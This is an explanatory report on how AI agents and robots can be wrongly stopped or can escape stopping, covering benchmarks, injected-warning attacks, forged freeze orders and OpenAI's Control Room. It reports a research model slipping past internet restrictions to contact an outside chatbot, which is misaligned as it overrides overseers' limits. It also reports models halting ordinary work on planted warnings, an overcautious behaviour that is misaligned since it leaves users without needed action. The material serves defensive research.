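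The figures are also rough because each model ran only 40 episodes, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 68 to 91 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 31 to 60 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. Barnes's paper gives the number of scenarios at this level as 20 in one place and 40 in another, so some episodes may have repeated a scenario. The defender's instructions listed every containment tool with examples of its use, which may have encouraged the models to use them. The study also had no human baseline, and a hurried analyst might isolate a few healthy machines too.

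It may be hard to train models to show restraint. In a preliminary experiment, Barnes trained a small open model using the same scoring, and it still took a wrong action in 70 per cent of episodes.

All four models now have successors, which may do better. *SecRespond* (2026) tested 23 models on the aftermath of break-ins on ten cloud machines, and no model found and repaired everything on any machine. The test measures thoroughness, so it is weak evidence of how many healthy systems a model would stop.

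### The same models can be too passive

Other tests have found the opposite failure, in which models dismiss real attacks. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, used language models to dismiss false alarms in a simulation modelled on Google's published infrastructure. The models dismissed 90 per cent of the false alarms they saw, but also 31 to 44 per cent of the real attacks. The results improved when a fixed policy sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and let the model close others only at high confidence. The model then dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to it in three simulated environments, but it dismissed four attacks in three other environments.

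*SentryBench* (Yusuf, Aditi and Mazed, 2026) put models in charge of an emergency-services desk with simulated tools. The models could dispatch responders, send public alerts, look up citizens' records or pass a case to a person. Some reports described clear emergencies, some were ambiguous, and some contained attacks meant to suppress a response or provoke an unwarranted one.

None of the three models took an unwarranted action on the ambiguous reports, but they missed many real emergencies. With no added defence, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to act on 37.5 per cent of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 44.4 per cent and GPT-5 on 62.5 per cent. The wording of the reports greatly affected the miss rate. Haiku 4.5 missed 18 per cent of emergencies that arrived as call transcripts but 83 per cent of those in terse disaster reports.

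All seven successful attacks suppressed a response, and no attempt to provoke one worked. This is better evidence against induced over-reaction than Barnes's results, because this benchmark includes attack-free cases for comparison. But the attack texts combined public collections of known injections with simple instructions, and the log experiments described earlier suggest that a false but plausible account of events might have worked better.

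Sonnet 4.5, which was tested in both experiments, hit a wrong target in 45 per cent of Barnes's episodes and in none of the ambiguous cases on the emergency desk. Part of the difference may be chance, since Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were tested on only 45 of the 190 scenarios, about nine of which would have been ambiguous. No errors in nine cases is compatible with a true error rate of up to 28 per cent. The tasks also differ. Barnes's task gives the defender a known intruder and a list of containment tools, while the emergency desk may have nothing to respond to. A company therefore can't infer a model's tendency to hit wrong targets from a general benchmark and has to test the model in the job it will do.

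Yusuf and colleagues also tried telling the models not to act when in doubt. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 then missed every emergency, and attack success fell by at most 3.7 percentage points. The researchers calculated the change in total harm as the harm from newly missed emergencies minus the harm from prevented attacks. By their estimates, the instruction increased total harm for all three models.

An instruction to hold back when in doubt has different effects in different automated containment systems. A response agent that follows it leaves a hijacked agent running. A guard model that follows it blocks a manufacturer's payment to its suppliers, which is what someone attacking those suppliers wants.

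Microsoft's Azure service runs a content filter in front of GPT-5. It rejected 11 to 15 attack prompts in each condition before the model saw them, but it also rejected some real emergencies. Counting those rejections as missed emergencies raises GPT-5's miss rate without any added defence from 62.5 to 66.7 per cent. A company that rents a model may therefore have its agent's inputs screened by a guard it did not choose and cannot tune.

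### Warnings that stop a robot

Induced over-reaction is easier to isolate in robots, because experimenters can compare a quiet room with one where someone shouts a warning. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) simulated a household robot whose language model receives a picture of the room, its task and a transcript of its microphone audio. The attacker can add a short safety warning to the transcript, perhaps by playing it from a hidden loudspeaker nearby, and needs no knowledge of the model.

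Models with no special defence stopped in fewer than 0.5 per cent of trials without an injected warning and in 9.6 to 40.4 per cent of trials with one, averaged over all the warnings tested. The injected warnings therefore caused nearly all of the stops. The six most effective warnings caused stops far more often than the average, and combining different warnings also made stops more likely.

| Model | One warning | The same warning twice | Two different warnings |
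|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 75.0% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 64.6% | 69.4% | 96.7% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 38.3% | 35.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 70.0% | 45.8% | 90.0% |

Steinberg and Gal hypothesise that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of one emergency, although a single attacker produced them all. This fits the models' written explanations for stopping, 63 per cent of which cited more than one type of signal after two different warnings, compared with 46 per cent after a repeated warning. The suggested weakness resembles the one in Enriquez's 18-account test.

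False warnings stopped the robot more often when it could not check them. A claimed fault inside the motor, which no camera can see, stopped it in 10.9 per cent of trials, compared with 2.4 per cent for a claimed spill on the floor. The robot had no access to the motor's temperature, which would have shown that the fault was not real.

The researchers then tried to fix the problem by instructing the models to treat all audio as unreliable. This cut the average rate of full stops from 67.6 to 11.7 per cent, measured with the five most effective warnings, but it also left every model responding to fewer than 7 per cent of genuine hazards. With this instruction, Qwen3-VL-32B stopped outright in only 10 per cent of trials, but some form of disruption occurred in 98 per cent, mostly because the robot kept acknowledging the warning instead of working.

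An instruction to obey only registered voices did little, with an average of 57.8 per cent, because a model cannot verify a voice from a transcript. Something outside the model has to verify it first. Removing the safety training from Qwen3-VL-32B did not help either. The model stopped in 14.5 per cent of trials, compared with 13.8 per cent before. At least in that model, the tendency to obey a warning seems to come from general instruction-following.

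Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FreezeVLA*, halted simulated robots differently, by slightly changing the camera image so that the model controlling the robot signalled it to do nothing, whatever its task. The attack worked in 76.2 per cent of attempts on average, ranging from 59.8 to 95.4 per cent across three models. It requires access to the model's parameters and does not involve any judgement about evidence.

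Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, list both studies as attacks on a robot's availability. Their survey covers 58 attack studies and finds that relatively few target availability directly, although many defences work by stopping the robot.

### Forcing every decision onto a person

Many designs avoid a wrong automatic stop by passing doubtful cases to a person. An attacker may then try to make every case doubtful.

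*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) measured this on an AI agent that schedules engine maintenance. A separate program predicts each engine's remaining life from sensor readings. Wear is irreversible, so the prediction should never rise and should fall by at most one cycle for each cycle the engine runs. A monitor compares each new prediction with the engine's recent history and hands the decision to a human planner if the difference is too large. The researchers set the threshold to send at most 5 per cent of an untampered engine's readings to a person on average. In their test on simulated engine data, 2.7 per cent were sent.

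They then altered the sensor readings to push the monitor over its threshold as often as possible. The agent made no wrong maintenance decisions, but 96.1 per cent of decisions were handed over to a planner. The researchers assume that a planner needs half an hour for each case, so 100 decisions would take about 48 hours of staff time, compared with less than an hour and a half in normal operation.

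This monitor has the weakness even though it uses a fixed formula, so replacing a language model with ordinary software does not remove it. Arunkumar and colleagues say they have no defence against the attack, but note that it is conspicuous, because a hand-over rate far above the usual level across a whole fleet is a sign of tampering. They recommend limiting how many cases each engine can send to a person, but did not test this. Operators would also have to decide what happens to cases over the limit. An attacker who fills the queue could then slip a harmful case through if the extra cases go ahead unchecked, or stop the work if they have to wait.

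The best-performing defence on the emergency desk can be abused in a similar way. It hands a dispatch to a person whenever the incoming text matches a known pattern of manipulation, and it lowered attack success and missed emergencies or left them unchanged. But anyone who can add such a pattern to a real emergency report can delay the ambulance. Yusuf and colleagues count every such hand-over as a success for the defence.

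### From blocked requests to frozen agents

The results for Llama Guard 3, Persona Guardrail and ConfGuard concern single requests or decisions. If a guard wrongly blocks one payment, the invoice agent can still make the next. Such an error leads to a freeze only if a response rule freezes the agent when the guard blocks its actions, and the chance of a wrongful freeze then grows with each step the agent takes. Suppose a guard wrongly blocks 2 per cent of the agent's legitimate steps, the errors are independent, and the agent takes 50 steps a day. If one block triggers a freeze, the chance of at least one wrongful freeze that day is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. Requiring three blocks in a day before a freeze reduces it to about 8 per cent.

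Counting blocks protects against chance errors much better than against an attacker. Text that makes a guard reject 97 per cent of requests would produce three blocks almost at once. The count would help against an attacker only if the blocks had to come from steps that do not share outside text, such as payments to unrelated suppliers.

Barnes's results are closer to freezing whole agents, because the defender acts on machines and accounts. Resetting the account that the invoice agent uses would stop all its work. No AI agents were among the targets, so the percentages do not apply to them, but the habit of acting before checking the particular target probably does. A simple safeguard would be for the enforcement point to reject a response agent's order unless the response agent has first looked up a trusted record about the agent named in the order. This would catch actions taken without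 evidence, but not those based on a misreading of it.

The image attack on robots has little relevance to office agents. The finding about varied warnings is more relevant, because a guard model that reads an email, a ticket and a shared log could mistake three planted claims for three independent sources. These experiments didn't test this on a guard that can freeze agents. The attack that forces a hand-over to a person applies most directly, because it needs only a rule that pauses doubtful work and an outsider who can make work look doubtful. Anyone who can send the manufacturer invoices may be able to make its agents' work look doubtful.

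The robots also stopped themselves, without a detector or an order. An invoice agent might do the same after reading a supplier's message that warns of fraud and asks for all payments to stop. The manufacturer would then find an idle agent but no record of a freeze. The harness should log when an agent decides to stop and which messages it had just read, so that staff can trace the stoppage to whoever sent the message.

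## Forged orders, false accusations and proof of authority

An attacker who can forge a freeze order can stop an agent without having to fool a detector. If the gateway in front of the manufacturer's tools carries out every correctly formatted freeze order, anyone who can reach the gateway can stop supplier payments. An attacker can also take over a program that is authorized to freeze or accuse other agents, and use it to send unjustified orders or false accusations. Signatures stop forged messages but do little against a compromised program, because it signs with a genuine key.

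### What an enforcement point checks before it obeys

Companies already exchange automated security notices about their users, and the same formats can carry notices about agents. *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) defines how one system, the transmitter, sends "security events" about an account, device or session to another, the receiver. A companion specification, *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), adds event types such as "session revoked" and covers "robotic" as well as human users. The OpenID Foundation, which publishes both, says adopters include Apple, IBM and Okta.

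Suppose the manufacturer's security tool orders the gateway to freeze the invoice agent. The gateway first checks the signature, a number that the sender computes from the message with a private key and that anyone can check with the matching public key. If someone alters the message, the check fails. The gateway must get the public key from an address it already trusts, since a forger could otherwise send their own key. A Shared Signals event must also declare its type, so that nobody can use a login token signed with the same key in place of an event.

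Tulshibagwale and colleagues require transmitters to publish keys only if they intend to sign, so a company that wants signed orders has to require signing itself. One of their examples uses an algorithm in which both sides hold the same secret, so any system that can check an order can also forge one. An intruder in one gateway could then freeze agents at every other gateway that accepts that secret.

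A valid signature identifies the sender but does not show that the sender has authority over the agent. The manufacturer's marketing software, for example, could have its own valid key but no authority to stop payments. Under Shared Signals, the receiver checks that the event names the issuer it expects on that channel, but this does not establish which agents the issuer may act on.

*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, describes an interface through which a security tool can tell another company's service to revoke all of a user's tokens. Parecki recommends giving the tool a credential that works only for these revocation requests. A service with many customers should accept a separate credential from each customer's identity provider, valid only for that customer's users.

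In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) tested a similar limit on requests between AI agents. In their simulation, each organisation runs a certificate authority that vouches for its own agents, and receivers reject an agent's certificate if another organisation's authority issued it. Attacks that used such a certificate failed 75 per cent of the time without any defence and every time with the check in place. The full set of defences added about 174 microseconds per request, but the simulation ran as a single process, so this figure excludes network delays. The experiments did not involve freeze orders, but they suggest that checking authority need not noticeably delay a justified freeze.

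The gateway must also determine which agent the order covers. A Shared Signals event can describe its subject with several fields, such as user, device, application and tenant (the customer organisation). Two descriptions match if every field is identical in both or missing from at least one. An event that names the manufacturer as tenant and the invoice agent as user therefore covers one agent. If a faulty transmitter leaves out the user field, the event covers every account in the company. The gateway should refuse a freeze order that does not name a single agent, unless the issuer has separate authority to stop a group.

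OpenID Foundation's *Provide Guidance and Examples for Edge Cases in Complex Subject Matching* (2025), a July 2025 entry in the working group's issue list, points out that the rules do not explain how to match nested descriptions or fields with several values, such as a list of network addresses. As a result, the same order could lead one gateway to freeze the agent and another to let it continue.

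Receivers must also ignore any fields they do not understand. If the manufacturer added a custom field to limit a freeze to payments above $10,000, a gateway that did not recognise the field would stop all payments. A transmitter can prevent this for fields that describe the subject by marking them as critical, because a receiver that cannot process a critical field must discard the event. Discarding the event avoids an overly broad freeze, but it may leave a hijacked agent running.

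Even a genuine order can be out of date. Shared Signals forbids an expiry time in events, to keep receivers from confusing them with other kinds of token, so the gateway has to set its own age limit. The limit has to allow for delays. In CAEP's sample notices, the transmitter issues each one 168 seconds after the session was revoked, and a transmitter that has paused its channel should hold events and send them later.

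An attacker may also copy a genuine order and send it again. Suppose the analyst has released the invoice agent after learning that two suppliers merged. If someone resends the original freeze order, its signature, issuer and target are still correct. Each order carries a unique identifier, so the gateway can refuse any order it has seen before. If it also refuses orders over a certain age, it needs to remember each identifier only until the order reaches that age. It should also refuse any order older than the last one it carried out for the same agent, so that a delayed freeze cannot override a newer release. The order must also name this gateway as its recipient, because otherwise someone who receives orders at one company could resend them to another company's gateway.

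The older *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) has the narrower purpose of letting a program cancel its own tokens, for example when the user logs out. It extends OAuth, a standard under which a service issues tokens to programs that act for a user.

| | Shared Signals event | OAuth token revocation | Global Token Revocation draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may send it | The transmitter set up for that channel | The program that holds the token | An identity provider or security tool |
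| What it affects | An account, device, session or larger group | One token, and possibly others based on the same permission | All of one user's tokens |
| Expiry time | Forbidden | None | Required in the recommended method, which suggests five minutes |
| Whether a signature covers the target | Yes, if the transmitter signs events | No signature; the program submits the token itself | No |

The last entry is a weakness. In Parecki's recommended method, the signed part of the request identifies the caller, the receiving service and the time, while the name of the user to log out is in a separate, unsigned part. Encryption protects both parts in transit, but many companies decrypt traffic at a proxy before it reaches the service, and whoever controls the proxy could replace the name. A freeze order should therefore include the agent's name in the signed part.

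### Denial of service through genuine orders

The security sections of these standards cover denial of service unevenly. Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that malicious programs could flood the revocation service, and that wrong hints about a token's type would make the service run extra database searches. They also consider an attacker who guesses tokens to revoke them. The service revokes a token only for the program that owns it, so the attacker would also need that program's identifier, and often its password. They argue that an attacker who had all of these could do much more harm by using the token than by revoking it, since after a revocation the program only has to ask its user for permission again.

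That reasoning works for a phone app, whose user is there to renew its access, but the invoice agent may run overnight with nobody there to do so. A thief may also hold a token that is of little use to them but whose revocation does a lot of damage. For example, if a token that can only read the invoice mailbox is revoked, the agent can't see the invoices it is supposed to pay. Revoking one token can also cancel others based on the same permission, so the damage may extend beyond the mailbox.

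Parecki states that his interface creates a new way to deny service, because a single request logs a user out everywhere. An attacker who took over the security tool could log out one user after another. He expects this to be obvious in audit logs, since many users would lose their tokens in a short time. But an attacker who wanted to stop only the invoice agent would need just one request, which would look routine. If the agent works through an employee's account, a justified order against the employee would also stop the agent.

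The security section of Shared Signals covers information leaks and the malicious removal of an account from an event channel, but not false events sent to lock someone out. CAEP's security section only refers to the one in Shared Signals. The IETF standard for pushing events to receivers, which Shared Signals builds on, has a section on denial of service.

The omission matters because Shared Signals lets each operator decide whether to treat an event as information, a reason to investigate or a command. CAEP's "risk level change" event, for example, reports whether an account's risk is now low, medium or high, and the specification recommends but does not require that the transmitter give a reason. In the specification's sample event, the risk falls from high to low because a password was found in a data breach, which is presumably a mistake. A gateway that treated such events as commands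 could verify this one's signature, issuer, target and age and still release a compromised agent.

The manufacturer should therefore treat a risk report from another company as evidence and accept freeze orders only from its own security tool. This does not help if an attacker takes over the tool, but it greatly reduces the number of systems they could use to stop payments.

### What possession of a secret proves

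Someone who finds a leaked credential usually has no authority over the account it belongs to. Under the OAuth rule, they could not revoke a leaked token, because it belongs to someone else's program. Other systems accept the leaked secret itself as grounds for revocation, which works only if those systems check the secret properly.

Certificate authorities issue the certificates with which websites prove their identity. A certificate contains a public key, and the website keeps the matching private key secret. If the private key leaks, the authority has to revoke the certificate. In 2017 the journalist Hanno Böck tested how authorities check reports of such leaks. He obtained certificates for his own test domains and reported their private keys as leaked, but the keys he submitted were fakes. Symantec revoked the certificate, while Comodo did not. Böck made the fake using only information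 that anyone can read in the certificate, so the same trick could have worked against someone else's website.

In RSA, a common type of key, the public key consists of two numbers, *n* and *e*, and the private key includes a secret number *d*. A sound check uses *d*. The authority picks a number *m*, computes *s* = *m*^*d* mod *n* (the remainder when *m*^*d* is divided by *n*), and confirms that *s*^*e* mod *n* equals *m*. A careless checker may only compare *n* in the private key file with *n* in the certificate, but *n* is public.

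Suppose a toy key has *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, and *m* = 4. Then *s* = 4⁷ mod 33 = 16, and 16³ mod 33 = 4, which equals *m*. A fake file with *n* = 33 and *d* = 9 passes the careless comparison, but it fails the sound check because 4⁹ mod 33 = 25, and 25³ mod 33 = 16 instead of 4.

GitHub, a site where developers store code, can verify reports of exposed credentials more easily than a certificate authority can. Developers sometimes publish their access tokens by accident, and someone who finds one can submit it to GitHub to have it revoked. GitHub issued the token, so it can check it against its own records. A certificate authority normally never receives a website's private key, so it has to test the submitted key mathematically.

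Someone who submits a genuine secret has proved that they could have used it. This does not prove a leak, since the submitter may be the owner. If the submitter is not the owner, the secret has leaked, and revoking it is right even if the submitter means harm. Possession also does not prove that the agent did anything wrong, or that the submitter has authority over the agent's other credentials.

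If a stranger submits the invoice agent's bank key, the manufacturer should revoke that key and issue a new one. The manufacturer does not yet have a reason to freeze the agent or withdraw its mailbox token. A malicious finder can still wait until the last day of the quarter to submit the key, so the manufacturer needs to be able to replace it within minutes.

### Governance services that lie

Authentication also doesn't help when an intruder controls the component that decides what an agent may do. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) studies this problem in SAGA, a system that controls which AI agents may contact one another. Its central service, the Provider, keeps a register of users and agents. When one agent requests contact with another, the Provider checks a usage counter and the rules set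 by the other agent's owner, then issues a one-time key.

SAGA's designers assumed that the Provider was honest. Laws and colleagues assumed that an attacker controlled part of it and could cause what computer scientists call Byzantine behaviour, where that part may deviate from the rules in any way, including by giving false information.

Researchers carried out 16 attacks, five of which disrupted contact between agents that had permission to talk. In one, the component that applies the rules denied contact regardless of what they were. In another, the database altered an agent's rules when it returned them, so the Provider blocked everyone. Others used up an agent's contact allowance too quickly or deleted its one-time keys. These attacks affect an agent much as a freeze would, but without a freeze order whose signature anyone could check. Attacks could also prevent a revocation. In one,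 the Provider confirmed an owner's request to revoke an agent but did not carry it out.

The strongest of the proposed defences runs several copies of the Provider's components and acts only when enough of them agree. Ordinary replication needs 2*f* + 1 copies to withstand *f* crashes, but withstanding *f* copies that may send false answers takes 3*f* + 1. With *n* copies, the system cannot wait for more than *n* − *f* answers, because *f* copies may never respond. But the missing copies may be working correctly and just slow, in which case *f* of the answers received may be false. The true answers must still outnumber the false ones, so *n* − 2*f* > *f*, which means *n* > 3*f*, or at least four copies to withstand one that sends false answers.

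On the most common type of request, this design achieved about 1 per cent of the original system's throughput. Laws and colleagues therefore also tested two defences with lower overhead, which detect lies after they have been told.

A separate verifier reads the messages to and from the Provider, along with the contents of the database, and works out what each answer should have been. It raises an alarm if it finds no legitimate reason for a denial, such as a rule against the contact, a used-up allowance or a lack of keys. In a test where a malicious component tampered with requests at random, the verifier detected every attack after a short delay. Monitoring kept about 95 per cent of the throughput. The verifier depends on having a complete record of the messages and a trustworthy view of the database, and on being out of the attacker's reach.

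To audit the Provider, an agent's owner sends it requests to which he knows the right answer. For instance, he can register two agents that may talk to each other and check that they can. If the Provider tampers with a fraction α of requests, and each audit makes *m* independent checks that always notice tampering, the chance that an audit catches it is 1 − (1 − α)^*m*. When α is 0.3 and *m* is 4, the chance is 76 per cent, and with an audit every 15 seconds detection takes about 20 seconds on average. With test requests making up a quarter of the load, auditing kept about 85 per cent of the throughput.

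This calculation assumes that the attacker treats the auditor like everyone else, as the attacker in the test did by tampering with all users' requests alike. But an attacker who wants to stop only the invoice agent can target that agent without recognising the auditor. α is then zero for the auditor's test agents, and the audit never detects the tampering. The manufacturer would be better off with monitoring, which checks every denial, or with audits that use the invoice agent's own account.

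Laws and colleagues also propose a hybrid that reserves full replication for the most sensitive agents and monitors the others, with as little as twice the original delay. Full replication may be more practical for freeze orders than the 1 per cent figure suggests, because such orders are rare. The researchers consider the delay from full replication reasonable for security-critical uses, compared with the language models' processing time of 8 to 34 seconds in the three test tasks. However, the throughput tests replicated only the database, so replicating the whole Provider would add somewhat more overhead.

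### How many accusers are enough

Replication ensures that the copies act on the same accusation, even if it is false. A system can test an accusation by asking several agents that work alongside the accused agent, and freezing the accused agent only if enough of them agree.

Suppose *n* agents can vote, not counting the accused, and up to *f* of them are malicious. The gateway counts signed votes, one per agent, and freezes the accused once it has *t* votes. To prevent the malicious agents from causing a freeze by themselves, *t* must be greater than *f*. The honest agents must also be able to cause a freeze if the malicious agents refuse to vote, so *t* can be at most *n* − *f*. Both conditions can hold only if *f* + 1 ≤ *n* − *f*, which means *n* must be at least 2*f* + 1. With seven voters, two of them malicious, any threshold from 3 to 5 works.

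This is fewer than the 3*f* + 1 copies that the Provider needs, because a trusted gateway counts the votes, while the Provider's copies have to reach agreement among themselves. If an intruder controls the gateway, the vote offers no protection.

The bound also holds only if every honest agent knows the truth. Often only a few have seen what the accused did, and an attacker could deceive some of the others. Let *w* be the number of honest agents that see a real attack and vote, and *d* the number that an attacker could trick into supporting a false accusation. The threshold must now satisfy *f* + *d* < *t* ≤ *w*. This condition does not depend on the total number of voters, so adding agents that saw nothing does not help.

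| Honest agents that see a real attack (*w*) | Honest agents an attacker can deceive (*d*) | Workable thresholds with two malicious agents among seven |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 3, 4 or 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | None |
| 5 | 1 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | None |

For the invoice agent, *w* could easily be 2 or less. Neither the agent that reads delivery notes nor the one that answers customers can see bank payments. Giving them access to the payment records would raise *w*, but it would also give a hijacker more places to read those records from.

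A high threshold protects well against deception only if the voters' mistakes are independent. Suppose a rigged message has a 10 per cent chance of deceiving each of the five honest agents. With a threshold of 3, the two malicious agents need the message to deceive only one honest agent, and the chance that it deceives at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. With a threshold of 5, it must deceive at least three, and the chance falls to 0.9 per cent. But if all five run the same model and read the same mailbox, a message that deceives one may deceive them all. In that case, the chance of a false freeze is 10 per cent at either threshold. Voters that use different models and different records would help more than extra voters of the same kind.

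### Accusations that cost the accuser

In 2006 Jolyon Clulow and Tyler Moore proposed a scheme for networks whose members have to police one another. A member that sees another misbehave sends out a signed accusation, and the network then expels both of them. Because one witness is enough, the scheme works even when too few members saw the misbehavior for a vote to succeed.

Removing the accuser along with the accused is meant to discourage false accusations, and it also limits them. Each malicious member can remove at most one honest member, so two malicious members in a network of seven can remove at most two of the five honest ones. Under voting, malicious members that reach the threshold can expel everyone else. However, honest accusers are removed too, and if three of them spot the same intruder at once, the network may lose all three.

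The limit disappears if new identities are easy to get, because an attacker can join again after each accusation. He gains from an accusation whenever removing the target is worth more to him than the trouble of getting another identity. In Nguyen and Husain's system, an agent's identifier is computed from its public key, and anyone can generate keys with almost no effort. Identities are scarce only because an organisation's certificate authority has to vouch for them. Another attack on SAGA let a user register without proving who they were, and a dishonest Provider could use it to supply an attacker with as many accusers as he needed.

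Hijacking weakens the scheme further, because the attacker gives up someone else's membership instead of his own. If he takes over the manufacturer's warehouse agent and uses it to accuse the invoice agent, the company loses both agents, while he loses only his foothold. He can cause the same loss without a foothold by sending an uncompromised warehouse agent a message that tricks it into making the accusation.

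A company could impose a milder penalty by suspending the accuser's right to accuse, rather than its membership, until a person has reviewed the case. A hijacked warehouse agent could then cause only one false freeze, and goods would keep moving during the review. An attacker could respond by baiting honest agents into false accusations, so that none of them can accuse when the real attack begins.

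## Suppressed containment, and what happens when the stop service fails

An intruder who controls an agent benefits for as long as a justified freeze fails to take effect. The intruder may not need to block the freeze, because the path from alarm to enforcement can also break by accident.

### Where a justified freeze gets lost

One cause is that nobody looks at the alarm in time. Suppose the manufacturer has one analyst, who can handle 12 alarms an hour at five minutes each, and 4 normally arrive. If someone provokes another 20 an hour, the backlog grows by 12 an hour. A genuine alarm about the invoice agent that arrives after two hours has 24 others ahead of it and waits two hours.

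A second analyst could only just keep up with this flood, but false alarms usually take less work to provoke than to examine. It helps more to group alarms from the same source and sort the queue by how much harm each agent could do. An attacker can still aim false alarms at the payment agent, where each one looks as urgent as the real one.

An order can also get lost. In the Shared Signals framework described earlier, the receiver acts when a notice arrives, so the agent keeps running if a notice is lost. Pausing the channel delays notices, but if an operator disables the channel, the transmitter does not keep them. The receiver can request a test notice to check that the channel works.

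Even an acknowledgement shows only that the notice arrived. In one of the attacks on SAGA, the central service confirmed a revocation but did not carry it out. The security tool should therefore check that the stop took effect, for example by confirming that the gateway refused the agent's next request.

Monitoring of the target may also stop. Receivers under Shared Signals can choose which accounts they get notices about. Tulshibagwale and colleagues warn in the specification that a malicious party may remove an account from a receiver's list so that the receiver is less likely to detect misuse of that account. The transmitter may keep sending notices after a removal, and receivers must accept them, but the specification neither requires this grace period nor sets its length.

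A company can go further by raising an alarm when a working agent is removed, and by regularly comparing the agents that hold credentials with those it monitors. OpenAI does something similar for its research models, constantly checking whether any are running outside its central stop system, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

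Finally, an agent can keep working on old authorisations after people believe it has stopped. Okta, which manages logins for other companies, has a "kill switch" in its product for AI agents. As of June 2026, this was a manual procedure in which an administrator disabled the agent's record, the application linked to it and the server that issued its tokens. The agent could then get no new tokens, but the ones it already had remained valid until they expired or someone revoked them.

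Okta planned to add automatic triggers. It told customers who needed a fast response to set up monitoring alerts in the meantime and keep written instructions for stopping an agent by hand.

An order can also fail, for example when a gateway wrongly rejects its signature or someone lifts the freeze on false grounds.

### Two and a half hours in September 2026

On 20 September 2026, a research model at OpenAI found a gap in the internet restrictions on its training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. No attacker was involved. OpenAI's monitoring system detected the behaviour and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run continued until someone shut it down manually, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

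Yeniçağ's *OpenAI'ın yapay zekaları DNS protokolü üzerinden internete sızdı* reports that the model got out at 09:50, the monitor raised a highest-priority alarm at 10:02, and the run ended at 12:34. Detection therefore took 12 minutes, and the run continued for another 2 hours and 32 minutes after the alarm.

NDTV quotes OpenAI as saying that the run had not stopped automatically as expected, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped". The alarm was not missed, and apparently no reviewer ignored it. When a run continues after a serious alarm, either the system determined that no stop was necessary or the stop failed. Staff who rely on automation may well assume the former.

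A clearer alert would have shown whether a stop order existed and whether it had taken effect. In many on-call systems, acknowledging an alarm keeps it from going to a second person, so one hesitant reviewer can delay the response indefinitely. The manufacturer could also set a deadline, so that the alarm goes to someone else if, after ten minutes, nobody has stopped the agent or recorded a reason to let it run.

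OpenAI afterwards paused some training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider. The slow stop was probably only one reason for the pause, since the July attack on Hugging Face had already led to another pause. But a company that cannot reliably stop one run has good reason to stop them all, so an attacker who suppresses a small freeze may cause a much larger one.

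### Soft-fail and hard-fail on the web

Designers must also decide what an enforcement point should do when it cannot reach the service that authorises an agent. The same problem arose when web browsers checked whether an authority had revoked a website's certificate. For years, many browsers queried the authority during each new connection, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). If they got no response, they usually connected anyway, which engineers call soft-fail.

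Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, explained in 2012 why this gave little protection. To use a stolen key, a thief generally has to sit between the victim and the real website, perhaps by running the Wi-Fi network in a café. From there he can also block the browser's request to the authority. Langley compared the check to a seat belt that snaps in a crash, because it fails when an attacker is present.

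Under hard-fail, the browser refuses to connect unless it gets an answer. Langley objected that this would break ordinary uses. A hotel's login page may require a secure connection while the hotel's network blocks all other traffic, including the revocation check, until the guest logs in. An outage at one authority would also make every website that relies on it unreachable, so an attacker could take those websites down by disabling the authority's servers.

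Browsers have largely avoided the problem by no longer querying the certificate authority when they connect to a site. Chrome relies on a list of selected revocations that Google compiles and sends out with updates. In 2025, Firefox introduced a compact list that covers far more certificates and stopped making OCSP queries for most of them. Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, closed its OCSP service that August.

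Certificate lifetimes are also getting shorter. Industry rules cut the maximum for new certificates from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and it will fall to 47 days in March 2029. Let's Encrypt offers certificates that last about six days, so someone who steals the key to one can use it for no longer than that, even if every revocation message fails.

Both methods work without a live answer, but revocations take effect after some delay. A browser with an old list still trusts a certificate revoked this morning, and an attacker who blocks updates can prolong the delay. Such delays would be far too long for an agent that pays bills, but a company can use the same methods with lifetimes of minutes.

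Hard-fail is also more practical inside a company than on the public web. The café attacker already controls the connection he needs to block, but an attacker would have to get into the manufacturer's network before he could cut its gateway off from the stop service. The manufacturer also runs a few gateways of its own, so it can test what happens when a check fails.

### How OpenAI's Control Room works

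On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built a central stop service that fails closed. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks the company's research workloads and can stop any of them. A workload is a job such as a training experiment, an evaluation or a data-processing task. It gets its text from an inference engine, which runs the model. ETV Bharat's *Explained* (2026) sets out the sequence:

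1. The researcher's code registers the job with Control Room, which returns a job identifier. Registration also links the job to an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is acceptably safe.
2. The job attaches its identifier to each request for model output.
3. Before it generates anything, the inference engine asks Control Room whether the job still has permission to run.
4. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier, and Control Room marks the job as stopped.
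5. The job's code keeps running and can keep making requests. At the next check, Control Room denies permission and the engine refuses the request.

The monitor is another model that examines the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, it can raise an alert or pause the job itself, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026).

Engines make so many checks that the system caches recent permissions. A stopped job can therefore continue for up to 35 seconds on a cached permission. OpenAI wants to reduce this delay to zero.

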